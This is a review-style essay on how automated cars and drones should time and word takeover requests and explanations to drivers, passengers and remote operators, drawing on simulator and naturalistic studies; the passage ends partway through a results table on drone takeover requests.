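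An average takeover time also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes an experiment in which 26 people drove a simulated car at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task. When nothing urgent was happening, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Some of the slow drivers may have been in no hurry, so 25.7 seconds is a poor estimate of how long they would take in an emergency, but designers should allow for that long a delay when a request doesn't convey urgency.

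Drivers also take longer to respond in heavy traffic. In one experiment covered by the review, younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Older drivers' times increased by a similar amount. Talking on the phone made much less difference, which suggests that much of the delay comes from working out what the surrounding vehicles are doing. A message that names the hazard might help drivers do this faster, but they also have to process the message when there is most to look at.

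The time budget also has to cover the manoeuvre. Seven seconds is a common budget in experiments with distracted drivers. The review lists eleven experiments that led to recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of them, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so those experiments can't show whether a longer budget would have been better.

The reviewers call the time added beyond the takeover time a "takeover buffer":

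**time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer**

Across ten of the eleven experiments, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds. Excluding one experiment with a recommended budget of 15 seconds lowers the average buffer to about 5.3 seconds. Another team compared buffers of three to six seconds directly and found that four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below its chosen limit.

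A longer time budget isn't always better, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The reviewers therefore expect outcomes to improve as the budget grows and then get worse, but they don't estimate where the peak is. It probably varies with the situation and the driver. In one experiment, seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h. In another, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

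Most of these results come from simulators. Wang and Zhou (2026) partly check them against real driving in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. They collected 16,446 clips of 364 drivers taking over from level 2 driver-assistance systems, and analysed 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following another vehicle. Drivers using level 2 systems are supposed to be watching the road, and they often took over without being asked. Without a common takeover request to measure from, the data can't confirm the takeover times above, but they show what happens after a driver intervenes.

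Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 events, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Drivers who braked or steered had often begun before the switch-off, but the time to collision could still fall. They needed a median of about two seconds after the switch-off to resolve the conflict, and an estimated quarter of the conflicts lasted longer than five seconds.

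A car closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 30 metres ahead has three seconds to a collision. For that time to start rising, the car has to slow down by more than 3.3 metres per second, every second, relative to the vehicle ahead. A light touch on the brake counts as a first input but doesn't slow the car that much. The road data therefore support the case for a buffer and give reason not to treat a fast first input as a successful takeover.

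### What two more seconds change

Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested how early a car must ask a driver who has stopped watching the road to take over in *Take over!* (2013). Thirty-two BMW employees rode in a simulated car at 120 km/h while doing a visual task. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. When the vehicle in front swerved and revealed a crash in their lane, the car signaled them to take over with a tone and an icon. Half had five seconds before they would reach the crash, and the other half had seven. A separate group drove the same route manually and received no warning.

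The analysis left out four people who had noticed the scene early. Among the remaining 28, those with five seconds made their first deliberate input after 2.10 seconds on average, compared with 2.89 seconds for those with seven. The seven-second group therefore took about 0.8 seconds longer to act, but still had about 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre.

The faster drivers generally drove worse. Drivers with five seconds braked more and checked their mirrors less, and three of them made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so a vehicle in the blind spot could have caused a second crash.

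Drivers who had seven seconds to take over from the automation still manoeuvred abruptly. Their peak acceleration averaged 5.7 metres per second squared, compared with 6.8 for drivers who had five seconds, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Manual drivers reached only 1.8 with seven seconds and 2.9 with five. Gold and colleagues conclude that two extra seconds didn't make up for having been disengaged from driving.

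Their experiment included no explanations, but it affects how to judge them. Reaction time alone can't show whether a message that delays the driver's first input by half a second distracted them or gave them a reason to look before steering.

This problem affects how we interpret an experiment in *Autonomous Driving* (2015) by Walch, Lange and colleagues. Thirty people watched videos in a simulated car that drove at 80 km/h towards a bank of fog, which the system supposedly couldn't handle. In two conditions, the car gave only the request "Caution: take over the wheel", either four or six seconds before the fog. In the third, it announced "Caution: fog" for two seconds and then made the request. Each person experienced every warning with no hazard, with a broken-down car in the fog, and with a sharp curve.

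People took significantly longer to touch the wheel when the car announced the fog before asking them to take over. Gundappa and colleagues attribute this delay to an explanation given in parallel with the request. In the original experiment, however, the reason came before the request, and timing started at the first warning. Someone who sensibly waited to be asked would count as up to two seconds slower than someone who received the request straight away. Putting a reason first can therefore postpone the takeover, but the delay isn't evidence that people had trouble understanding the reason.

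Drivers who had just looked up from a video could also touch the wheel without knowing what was ahead. They took 1.75 seconds on average across all conditions. Braking is a slightly better measure of how they dealt with the hazard. With a broken-down car ahead, 56.7% of people who had heard about the fog braked within ten seconds, compared with 50.0% and 53.3% for the two plain requests. These differences are small, and Walch and colleagues treat the braking data as descriptive. The experiment gives no good reason to think two seconds of explanation made people drive better or worse.

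### Early warnings and early reasons

An early warning can prepare a driver without requiring an immediate response. *Priming Drivers before Handover in Semi-Autonomous Cars* (van der Heiden, Iqbal and Janssen, 2017) tested this with 24 drivers in a simulator. In some drives, participants typed up a video lecture or entered calendar events on a phone while the car drove itself. In every condition, a voice said "Automation disabled" one second before the handover. In two of the three conditions, beeps also started 20 seconds before this voice warning.

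One version played short bursts of beeps 20, 10 and 1 seconds before the voice. The other played beeps throughout, at intervals that shrank from 1,000 to 50 milliseconds. The drivers then faced fog, roadworks, a parked car or a dog crossing the road.

With the early beeps, drivers looked at the road more before the handover, put the phone task aside sooner and reacted faster to the hazard. The researchers had expected advance notice to let drivers stop the other task at a convenient point, such as the end of a sentence, and so return to driving less preoccupied with it. They considered the accelerating beeps especially promising because the quickening pace conveyed growing urgency.

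The comparison favours the early warning, though, because the same drivers had only one second's notice in the drives without beeps. It doesn't show that beeps 20 seconds ahead are better than an ordinary takeover request seven or ten seconds ahead. The beeps also gave no reason, so their success shows that time to prepare is valuable, but not whether an explanation would add anything.

Wiehr and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of early notice from that of the explanation itself. Gundappa and colleagues report that drivers generally preferred a system that gave the explanation 30 seconds before the critical situation and the takeover request 15 seconds before it. They liked it more than systems without an early alert and more than one that gave the explanation together with the request. They also preferred an early warning with no explanation to an explanation that came only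 with the request, so they apparently valued the notice more than the reason. The simulator study had 23 participants, and these preferences can't show that the favored system led to safer takeovers.

There is some evidence that early information can also improve driving. Gundappa and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers who received early audio-visual explanations of a suitable manoeuvre responded faster and had more time before a potential collision. A message that gives only the cause may not have the same effect, because drivers must still choose the manoeuvre themselves.

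Reviews report that people trust a car more if it explains itself before acting, but this evidence is largely about people's attitudes. More trust helps if the person had been rejecting a reliable system, but it can also make a driver less inclined to look up from the phone. An explanation given after a takeover cannot affect that takeover, but Gundappa and colleagues cite research in which it improved trust and understanding, and they suggest that it can influence later driving. For example, a driver who learns that low sun blinded the camera may watch the road more closely the next time the sun is low.

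The experiments therefore support different parts of a strategy. Gold and colleagues show that drivers benefit from more time, van der Heiden and colleagues show that an early signal prepares them, and Wiehr and colleagues show that people like getting the reason early. To test whether the reason itself improves driving, researchers would need to warn two groups equally early, include a reason for only one of them, and compare how they handle the hazard.

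### A 3.2-second reason in a seven-second budget

Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h receives a report that a broken-down lorry is blocking its lane beyond a bend. The car can't change lanes by itself, so the driver has to take over. It could say, "A broken-down lorry is blocking the right-hand lane just beyond the bend." In a drone takeover experiment, Gundappa and colleagues used a sentence of the same length, twelve words. Their synthetic voice spoke it in 3.2 seconds, compared with the 4.8 seconds it would take at 150 words a minute. Their shortened version, two phrases long, took 2.1 seconds.

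Assume that the driver needs 2.89 seconds after the request, like the average driver with a seven-second budget in the experiment by Gold and colleagues. The driver then needs time to brake or change lanes. For this, four seconds is a reasonable minimum, based on the comparison of buffers above. If the car gives the reason before the request, the time account becomes:

**message + takeover time + buffer ≤ time to the hazard**

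For the full sentence, the left side is 3.2 + 2.89 + 4 = 10.09 seconds, about three seconds too long. The table shows how much time each plan leaves for the manoeuvre.

| Plan | First input, counted from seven seconds before the lorry | Time left for the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Tone alone | 2.89 s | 4.11 s |
| Short reason, then request | 4.99 s | 2.01 s |
| Full reason, then request | 6.09 s | 0.91 s |
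| Beep, 1.5 s pause, full reason, then request | At least 7.59 s | None |
| Full reason 30 s ahead, tone 7 s ahead | 2.89 s | 4.11 s |

If a message starts with the beep and pause that Gundappa and colleagues used, the car reaches the lorry before the driver touches the controls. Without the pause, the driver has 0.91 seconds, which is still too short for a lane change. Even the short reason takes up half the time the driver would otherwise have for the manoeuvre.

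A car could also sound the tone and start speaking immediately, without making the driver wait. The average driver would then act 0.3 seconds before the sentence ended. This is faster, but the driver has to decide what to do before hearing where the lorry is. The driver might be able to use the most important words if they came first, as in "Lorry, right lane". The tone-only experiment can't show whether speech at that moment helps or distracts.

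Giving the same reason 30 seconds ahead solves most of the problem. The sentence ends 26.8 seconds before the lorry, so the driver has nearly 20 seconds before the tone to put down the phone and look at the road. The driver still has 4.11 seconds after the tone, but already knows what is beyond the bend and may have checked the left lane.

This requires a report from another vehicle or a traffic service, because a car at 120 km/h covers a kilometre in 30 seconds and can't see a lorry that far away behind a bend. The calculation also uses an average. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given seven seconds first steered after 3.65 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.33 seconds. A driver one standard deviation slower would steer after almost five seconds and have about two seconds left, even with the tone alone.

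### Choosing a strategy by the time left

When there are only a few seconds to react, the vehicle should alert the driver and, if it can, start acting by itself. A tone is enough at first, and any spoken or written message should be short enough for the driver to take in while reaching for the wheel. The explanation can follow when the danger is over.

Slowing down is usually a better use of these seconds than speaking. In Walch and colleagues' general plan for a handover, the car starts to slow down at the same time as it alerts the driver. In the lorry example, if the car brakes from 120 to 80 km/h at 3 metres per second squared as soon as it sounds the tone, it reaches the lorry after about 9.6 seconds instead of 7. That is almost enough time for the full sentence, though listening to it isn't the best use of the driver's time. Braking hard can endanger following vehicles, so the car has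 to check that the road behind is clear enough. If the driver never responds, the car has to manage alone, for instance by stopping at the side of the road.

A budget of about ten seconds leaves room for a short reason. Giving two phrases before the request brings the total to 2.1 + 2.89 + 4 = 8.99 seconds, while the full sentence takes slightly too long even for an average driver. Sounding the request first and adding the phrases straight after it is safer, because a driver who is ready can act without waiting. This recommendation is based on these timings and on the delay that Walch and colleagues observed when the reason came first. None of the experiments above tested a spoken reason with a ten-second budget.

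With thirty seconds' warning, the vehicle can give the reason first and ask the driver to take over later, as in the system that drivers preferred in the study by Wiehr and colleagues. The early message should make clear that the driver doesn't have to take over yet, for example "Lorry blocking the right lane in one kilometre. Get ready to take over." The request can come about 15 seconds before the hazard, or later if the driver is already watching the road. If the driver goes back to the phone before then, a repeated or accelerating signal can regain their attention.

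Whether a car can give this much notice depends on the reason for the takeover. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) mentions bad weather, construction zones and missed lane boundaries as possible reasons. A construction zone may be on a map well before the car gets there, and a forecast can warn of fog. But lane markings can disappear without warning, which leaves the driver only the few seconds of notice that the cameras provide.

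An early explanation is also more likely to become wrong before the car reaches the hazard. If someone tows the lorry away 20 seconds before the car arrives, the car should withdraw the warning and tell the driver that the lane is clear. Otherwise, the driver finds an empty road beyond the bend and may pay less attention to the next early message.

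## Choosing what to say and how to present it

A car that speaks 150 words a minute can say five words in two seconds. Those words might cover what the car is doing, why it is doing it, why it isn't doing something else, or how sure it is. Designers also have to decide whether the car should speak at all, since a screen, a light or a vibrating seat can convey some of the same information.

### The action, the reason, or both

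Koo and colleagues tested messages about a car's action and the reason for it on drivers who were steering. Sixty-four students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator built from part of a Ford Mustang. When debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared, the car braked by itself. One group heard "Car is braking", a second heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

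The researchers recorded six measures of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. The only significant difference was in how often the car strayed over the edge of the road. Drivers who heard only the action strayed 2.81 times on average, while those who also heard the reason strayed 1.06 times. Among drivers who didn't hear the action, adding the reason made no difference.

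The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against saying "Car is braking" on its own than for expecting "Obstacle ahead" to improve driving, because drivers who heard only "Obstacle ahead" did about as well as those who heard nothing. Even the difference in straying is uncertain, because its p-value is about 0.01 and a standard correction for testing six measures would require about 0.008 or less.

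Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" makes drivers feel that the car has taken charge, so they pay less attention even to the steering, which is still their job. The message also leaves them wondering why the car is braking when they should be looking for the cause.

Drivers liked the reason alone best and the combined message least, although the group with the combined message stayed on the road best. Koo and colleagues recommend giving both the action and the reason in safety-critical situations and the reason alone elsewhere. But their combined message put the reason last, so drivers heard "obstacle" only two seconds into it. The voice and the braking were about one second apart, so even if the voice came first, the car was already slowing before the driver heard why. "Obstacle ahead, braking" would give both facts in 1.2 seconds with the reason first. The experiment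 didn't test a message in that order, so we don't know whether drivers disliked the amount of information or its order.

Agreeing in advance on what a short message means also saves time. If drivers learn before setting off that "Obstacle ahead" means the car is about to brake, those two words convey both the action and the reason.

Drivers prefer short messages on real roads as well as in simulators. *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, a Stanford dissertation, describes two simulator experiments with spoken alerts and two experiments with a visual display in a real car on public roads. In all four, drivers strongly preferred being kept informed, but too much information overwhelmed them.

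### Why the car didn't do something else

Suppose a car waits behind a stopped bus. "Waiting for the bus" gives a reason, but a passenger who expected the car to overtake may still be puzzled. "Not overtaking because a car is coming" answers that passenger's question. This is a contrastive explanation, which gives the reason for one choice over another. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues report that a 2021 study by Omeiza and colleagues compared answers to "why", "why not", "what if" and "how" questions, and found that "why not" explanations improved people's understanding the most.

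People seldom ask for a contrast in those words, however. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, collected over 300 questions from 17 people who watched 30-second driving videos. The participants believed that the videos came from a self-driving car and that they were chatting with the car afterwards. In fact, a researcher typed the answers. The questions fell into five groups:

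| What people wanted | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To know the car's situation and condition | 15.5% | "Are your sensors working?" |
| To check their own theory of what happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
| To challenge a decision | 18.5% | "Why did you advance when there was a car in front of us?" |
| To regain trust after something went wrong | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" |
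| To learn what such cars can do and how they work | 23.3% | "How often can you detect road signs?" |

Participants asked few explicit "why not" questions, but many of their challenges implied one. Someone who asks why the car advanced probably thinks it should have waited. Software that compares the car's action with an alternative only when a user explicitly asks "why not" would therefore miss many questions that call for that comparison.

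These shares would probably differ on an ordinary journey. Four of the six videos each person saw showed a crash or near-crash, and people had few questions about the uneventful ones. The videos also came from a study of human drivers, so the supposedly autonomous car made human mistakes that passengers would have good reason to challenge. In one example from the dataset, a driver rummages through the glove compartment and then runs over a kerb.

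Molaei and colleagues then tested whether answering questions helps. They divided 83 people into four groups, who received no explanation, a fixed text, answers to their questions, or both. The group that received both understood the car's decisions better than the groups that received no explanation or only answers. In the first study, participants had often struggled to ask comprehensive questions, so the text may have given people a place to start. A car could likewise give a short reason without being asked, then answer questions.

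Participants in the first study asked three or four follow-up questions for each main one, and a driver who must act in seconds has no time for such a conversation. If the car explains, without being asked, why it did one thing rather than another, the explanation helps only if it addresses the alternative the person has in mind. It is true only if the car actually rejected that alternative for the stated reason.

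### How specific the reason should be

A specific explanation such as "Cyclist ahead on the left" gives people more information than an abstract one such as "Obstacle ahead", which could mean a dog, a lorry or a fallen branch. People can also check the specific one against what they see. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports an experiment in which 39 people heard both kinds while riding in an immersive simulator. Both kinds made them feel safer and less anxious, and neither was significantly better. But with specific explanations, more people thought about taking over from the car at certain points.

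It isn't clear whether specific explanations are good or bad. They give people more chances to notice the car's mistakes, but also more to worry about. A driver who has noticed a mistake should think about taking over, but one who interrupts a car that is driving well may create a hazard.

A follow-up, *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), varied how often the car's perception system made errors. Participants felt safest when a car with few errors gave specific explanations, and were less anxious than when it gave abstract ones. Some still found the specific explanations wordy and repetitive.

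If a car often misidentifies objects, vague explanations can hide its poor perception and keep passengers calm when they have reason to be concerned. For example, "Obstacle ahead" remains true even if the car mistakes a dog for a child. How much detail people like is a separate question from how they react when they notice that an explanation is wrong.

A reasonable compromise is to name the object when the car has classified it with high confidence and the name would affect what the person does. "Cyclist" is worth saying because a cyclist may wobble or turn, but knowing the make of a parked van wouldn't change what the person does.

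### Showing uncertainty

The simplest way to express uncertainty is to add "probably" to a sentence. A display can instead show the car's uncertainty continuously, so the driver knows when to pay more attention. Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested one that used a seven-bar scale in the instrument cluster. Drivers who had the display took control faster than those who didn't, and spent more time on other activities. The display may have helped them judge when it was safe to look away.

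A simpler signal can also help. In another simulator experiment, some drivers had a symbol that showed when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, they had more time left before a collision than drivers without the symbol. They also knew more about the system's fallibility, yet gave it higher trust ratings.

*Automation Transparency* describes a simulator study with several levels of uncertainty. Drivers who received this information adjusted where they looked as the level changed, and took over more safely. However, the visual display significantly increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks. Helldin and colleagues found that drivers spent more time on such tasks, but the two studies may both be right, since a driver who keeps checking a display could spend longer on a task and still do it badly.

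Because drivers can miss changes on a dashboard between glances, Kunze (2017) proposed less obtrusive signals, with separate information about steering and speed control. This separation could help, because a driver who knows that the steering is uncertain has a reason to hold the wheel. From a single set of bars, drivers can tell when to look up but not what to look for. A message such as "Lane markings faint" gives them both pieces of information, but it takes longer to take in than a change in the bars.

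Designers also have to decide whether the car should report objects that it may have misidentified. If it reports only high-confidence detections, people can't tell whether silence means a clear road or a doubtful detection. In an experiment with a driver-assistance display in poor visibility, people performed better when the system passed on uncertain information than when it withheld everything below a confidence threshold. Reporting uncertain detections also causes more false alarms, which matter more to a driver who must react than to a passenger watching a screen.

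### How drivers explain their own decisions

In most of these experiments, researchers wrote the messages. *NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead recorded experienced drivers explaining their own decisions. Thirty-five people, including five driving instructors, drove a 14.5-kilometre route through Brisbane in a car without automation. They explained some actions aloud during the drive and others afterwards, while watching 15-second video clips. The resulting dataset covers 2,050 events.

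The researchers also labelled each explanation using Endsley's three levels of situation awareness:

| | During the drive | After the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 1,273 | 1,110 |
| Median length | 13 words | 19 words |
| Mention something the driver noticed | 89.0% | 83.3% |
| Say what it meant for the driving | 93.6% | 91.3% |
| Predict what might happen | 69.1% | 70.2% |

Explanations given during the drive used more words about position and control, such as where another vehicle was. Explanations given afterwards more often reconstructed the scene. They were longer, but about 59% of both kinds contained all three levels.

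The difference in length may not come from the timing. The team postponed discussing events that were unsafe or impractical to talk about while driving, so the later explanations probably cover more demanding situations. Only 333 events have both kinds of explanation, and in many of these the driver's first answer had been too short. The interview after the drive also included up to four set questions, including what could have happened otherwise, which prompts both a longer answer and a prediction.

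The share of drivers' explanations that contain predictions depends heavily on who labelled them. In a sample that three annotators checked, two found predictions in 71.9% and 59.7% of explanations, but the third found them in only 13.2%. The annotator who found 71.9% labelled most of the dataset alone.

These explanations are a better model for messages to passengers than for takeover requests. A 13-word explanation takes 5.2 seconds to say, which is longer than a five-second time budget. When researchers prompted drivers for an explanation, they waited until the driver had completed the action, but a takeover request has to come before the action.

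In one of the paper's examples, a driver notices an amber light, decides to slow down, and worries that the car close behind might not stop in time. An automated car could tell a passenger all of this. A driver about to take over may find it most useful to hear about the car behind, because they can already see the light.

### Wording for different situations

Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how wording varies with the driving situation in *X-Blocks*. They used 16,392 explanations, with a median length of 13 words, written by people who watched American driving videos and described them from a driving instructor's point of view. Language models sorted the explanations into 32 situations, such as following a vehicle, obeying a traffic signal or making way for a cyclist.

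People usually used words specific to the situation. At traffic lights they used "red", "green" and "stopped", and around emergency vehicles they used "ambulance" and "flashing". In bad weather they mentioned rain, snow and wipers. Words such as "road" and "lane" appeared across many situations, so a message with only these words would explain little about why this moment is different.

People also structured their explanations differently depending on the situation. Explanations of turns usually gave a movement and a direction, while explanations of stops at signs or lights often needed only a verb and what the car had stopped for. Planned manoeuvres, such as overtaking or preparing to leave a road, often took several phrases. For sudden hazards, people tended to give the reason in one short clause. A car could follow the same pattern, with "Moving right for the exit after the bridge" for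 a planned lane change and "Swerving for debris" for an emergency.

Zadeh and colleagues checked the automatic sorting against two human experts. It matched them in 91.45% of cases where the experts agreed with each other, but in only 60.22% when compared with labels they had settled by discussion. Some explanations fit more than one situation, so a car that chooses its wording by category will sometimes choose badly.

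The study also had no drivers or passengers listening to the explanations. The people writing them were under no time pressure, so they may have used short clauses for sudden hazards because there was less to describe. Their wording is likely to sound natural, but experiments are needed to show whether it helps a driver respond.

### Choosing a channel

Each way of presenting a message makes different demands on the person. The table lists the main trade-offs, which are inferred from how each channel works rather than from one experiment comparing them all.

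| Channel | Best use | Cost in attention | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Requests and short reasons | Leaves the eyes free, but competes with conversation | About 0.4 seconds a word |
| Text | Details that someone may need to reread | Draws the eyes away from the road | A glance plus reading time |
| Icon | A few familiar hazards | A brief glance | Very little if the person knows the icon |
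| Head-up display | Marking where a hazard is | Keeps the eyes forward, but can clutter the view | Very little if the person is looking ahead |
| Light strip | Direction or growing urgency | Works at the edge of vision, but is easy to miss in sunlight | Very little, but gives no reason |
| Vibration | Getting attention | Works wherever the person is looking, if they are touching the seat or wheel | Very little, but gives no reason |

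At 120 km/h, a car travels 33 metres while its driver reads a message for one second. A driver who hears the message can keep watching the road, which favours speech when the driver has to act, provided that the sentence is short.

The experiments don't show that one channel is always fastest. Huang and Pitts (2022), in *Takeover requests for automated driving*, found that both younger and older drivers responded faster to combinations that included vibration. In another experiment, visual signals shortened reaction times but sounds didn't, although both improved people's awareness of the situation. Politis and colleagues (2017) compared visual, sound and vibration signals, alone and in every combination. Drivers who received only a visual signal strayed furthest sideways after taking over. A visual signal can therefore prompt a quick response without leading to steady driving.

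Sound can also inform drivers without speech. A simulator study of scheduled takeovers tested lowering the background music, making the road noise louder, and doing both. These changes improved drivers' reaction times and situation awareness without annoying them, and the combination worked particularly well. Hearing the road more clearly can remind people that they will soon be driving, but it can't convey specific information such as a lane closure.

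The AAA Foundation, an American road-safety research organisation, advises designers to make alerts more intense as the available time decreases. It also recommends staged alerts, such as a visual signal followed by a sound. For a planned takeover, a light strip could start to glow, and a voice could follow if the driver doesn't respond. In an emergency, the first stage would waste time that the driver needs.

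The information may also determine the channel. Kaufman (2025), in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, studied an AI coach that taught people to drive a racing car in a full-motion simulator. One version displayed the racing line, the best path round the track. A path is easy to show but hard to describe, while the reason for braking before a bend is easier to describe. Kaufman concludes that the channel has to suit the task and the learner's mental capacity. However, his learners could practise and improve, whereas a driver may rarely get a takeover request.

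### Sound and image together

A car can combine channels to reach a distracted driver, but results conflict on whether this helps. Shull and colleagues (2022) found that drivers took over earlier when the car used both sound and images. Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the combination led to worse decisions.

These findings can both be true, because a driver can respond quickly but badly. Huang and Pitts found that shorter notice made takeovers faster but poorer, much as Gold and colleagues found when they compared five seconds' notice with seven. A loud, conspicuous warning might have the same effect as short notice if it makes drivers feel they must act at once.

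Whether it matters that a warning draws the driver's eyes to a screen could depend on the task. If braking is the only sensible response, the driver mostly needs to react quickly. If the driver has to choose a gap in the next lane, looking at the screen may keep them from checking the mirror, which they need to do to choose well.

The design of a warning can also affect how people drive when the task stays the same. In one simulator comparison, drivers took over at nearly the same time whether the warning combined sound with images or sound with vibration, but they decelerated harder with sound and vibration. Design is therefore a plausible explanation for the conflict, but not the only one.

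To find out whether the task or the design of the warnings makes decisions worse, researchers could test the same warnings with one hazard that only calls for braking and another that requires a choice of lane. For each hazard, some drivers would see an image that repeats the spoken message, and others would see an image that adds new information. The task would be responsible if decisions got worse only when drivers had to choose a lane, and the design would be responsible if they got worse only when the image added information.

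In the meantime, designers can avoid making a driver read one sentence while listening to another. A sound or vibration can prompt the driver to look up, and a marker on the windscreen can show where the hazard is. These signals carry different information, as the Queensland reviewers seem to recommend.

### Signals to pedestrians

A car that gives way to a pedestrian could display "Stopping" or "Cross". "Stopping" describes what the car is about to do, while "Cross" tells the pedestrian what to do. Designers have good reason to prefer "Stopping", because the car can report its own plan accurately but can't rule out that a motorcycle is about to overtake it. A child on the other side of the road may also follow a "Cross" message meant for an adult at the kerb, and walk into the path of another car.

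The word "Stopping" on a car's display leaves the pedestrian to check the other traffic and decide whether to cross. The message still has to match the car's movement, since people outside judge a car partly by how it drives. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite research in which a self-driving car's speed and distance had the most influence on cyclists' trust. The car should therefore start to slow down visibly before or as it displays the word. If it has to move off again, the display should change before the car moves.

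### One message for three people

Suppose a car detects something in its lane on a narrow road, and its software produces this complete explanation: "The car is slowing for an unidentified object, probably a branch, which is blocking its lane; it can't go round because it can't see whether the oncoming lane is clear." At 30 words, this takes 12 seconds to say. Omeiza and colleagues point out that the detail, type and channel of an explanation should depend on who receives it and why. Here are versions for three people:

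| Person | Message | Presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Driver with five seconds | "Take over. Obstacle in lane." | Tone and vibration, with speech starting immediately |
| Passenger in a car that has stopped | "There's something in our lane, probably a branch. The car can't see if it's safe to go round, so it's waiting." | Speech, with a camera view and the option to ask questions |
| Remote operator | "Car 12 stopped. Lane blocked, probably by a branch. Oncoming lane visible for 40 m. Wait, reroute (+6 min) or approve passing?" | Text beside live video |

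The driver's message takes two seconds, about as long as drivers given five seconds' warning took to act, on average, in the experiment by Gold and colleagues. The request comes first so that the driver can act on it at once. The message omits "Slowing" because the driver can feel the car slow, and because announcing the car's action may encourage the driver to leave the problem to the car. "Obstacle" replaces "probably a branch" because it is shorter, and the driver must avoid the object whatever it is. The message also omits "Go round" because the car can't determine whether that is safe. The car should start braking while it speaks.

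The passenger's message takes 8.4 seconds, which is acceptable because the car has stopped and the passenger has nothing to do. It includes the contrast that the driver's version leaves out, because a passenger who sees a small branch may well wonder why the car doesn't drive round it. "Probably" is useful because the passenger may see that the object is a piece of plastic. The message contains no request, so the passenger doesn't have to wonder whether to take control. They can ask how long the wait will be.

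The operator may be supervising several cars, so the message identifies the car it is about. The operator can't look out of the windscreen, so the message also gives how far the cameras can see along the oncoming lane. It ends with the available choices, which the driver had no time to hear and the passenger can't make. Text lets the operator reread the message while checking the video, if there is enough time. Gundappa and colleagues compared full sentences with fragments for drone operators who had only seconds to decide. The text and the video should both show when the car sent them, so that the operator can spot an outdated message.

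## Explaining a drone's decisions to its operator

A drone's operator has no windscreen to look through, and has to check an explanation against a camera picture and sensor readings.

The picture is also slightly old. In an invented example, a drone flies at 15 metres a second over a radio link with a delay of 0.4 seconds each way. The operator's screen shows the scene as it was six metres earlier, and the drone flies another six metres before a command reaches it. For a remote operator, the time account therefore needs two more terms:

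**detection + generation + link delay + delivery + comprehension + action + link delay ≤ time to the hazard**

A drone can also escape upwards or downwards, so the operator has more options to choose from and can make more kinds of mistake. Even "left" can be ambiguous, because the left of a drone flying south is on the right of a map with north at the top. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for supervising drone fleets, describes how operators must repeatedly rotate views in their heads to match a command to the drone's orientation. An instruction such as "move towards the river" avoids the problem if the river is visible on both the map and the camera.

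*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared drones and ground vehicles directly. Eighteen students and researchers at Cranfield University monitored a simulated ground vehicle in some trials and a drone in others. In each trial, up to three other vehicles or drones closed in from about 50 metres away at 15 metres a second, which left just over three seconds. Hazards could come from 8 positions around the ground vehicle and 14 positions at three heights around the drone.

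People reported lower situation awareness and a higher workload when they monitored the drone. They said the scene was more demanding and that they understood less of it, but they didn't report having less attention to give. These ratings, given after each trial, can reflect confidence more than knowledge. The drone scenes also had more hazard positions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of height from the effect of having more places to watch.

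The same people tried a vest that vibrated on the side a hazard was coming from. They reported better awareness with the vest than with the camera views alone, and no increase in workload, even when the screens were off. But the vest pointed to each hazard, while people using only the screens had to search four camera views for it. A marker on the screen might have helped as much. The vest gave only a direction, and an operator choosing a response usually needs a reason as well.

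### Adding a reason to a drone's takeover request

Gundappa and colleagues tested whether giving operators a reason helps them choose. They recruited 400 people online, most of whom probably had little or no experience flying drones, and assigned 80 to each of five designs for a takeover request. Each person watched ten videos from a set of 20 scenarios. In each video, a simulated drone flew by itself for 20 to 30 seconds and then got into difficulty.

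The takeover request lasted ten seconds. The video then stopped, and the person had seven seconds to choose one of six responses: go up, down, left or right, or land in one of two ways. At least one response was right and at least one was wrong. In one scenario, strong wind at high altitude made the drone unstable in front of a mountain. Someone who saw only the mountain might send the drone higher, but the instructions had warned that the wind would be stronger there.

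All five designs showed icons for readings such as wind speed, altitude and battery level. They differed in what drew attention to the relevant ones:

- two beeps, ten seconds apart
- a beep, with the relevant icons highlighted
- a beep, highlighted icons and a spoken sentence giving the reason
- the same, but with short phrases instead of a sentence
- a beep and a spoken sentence, with each icon lighting up only when the voice mentioned it

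The table below shows the results for the first three designs. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that each scenario received about the same number of answers.

| Request | Correct in all 20 scenarios | Correct in 13 selected scenarios | Correct in the other 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beeps only | 48.74% | 48.74% | About 49% |
| Highlighted icons | 51.32% | 56.86% | About 41% |
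| Highlighted icons and a spoken sentence | 57.32% | 67.63% | About 38% |

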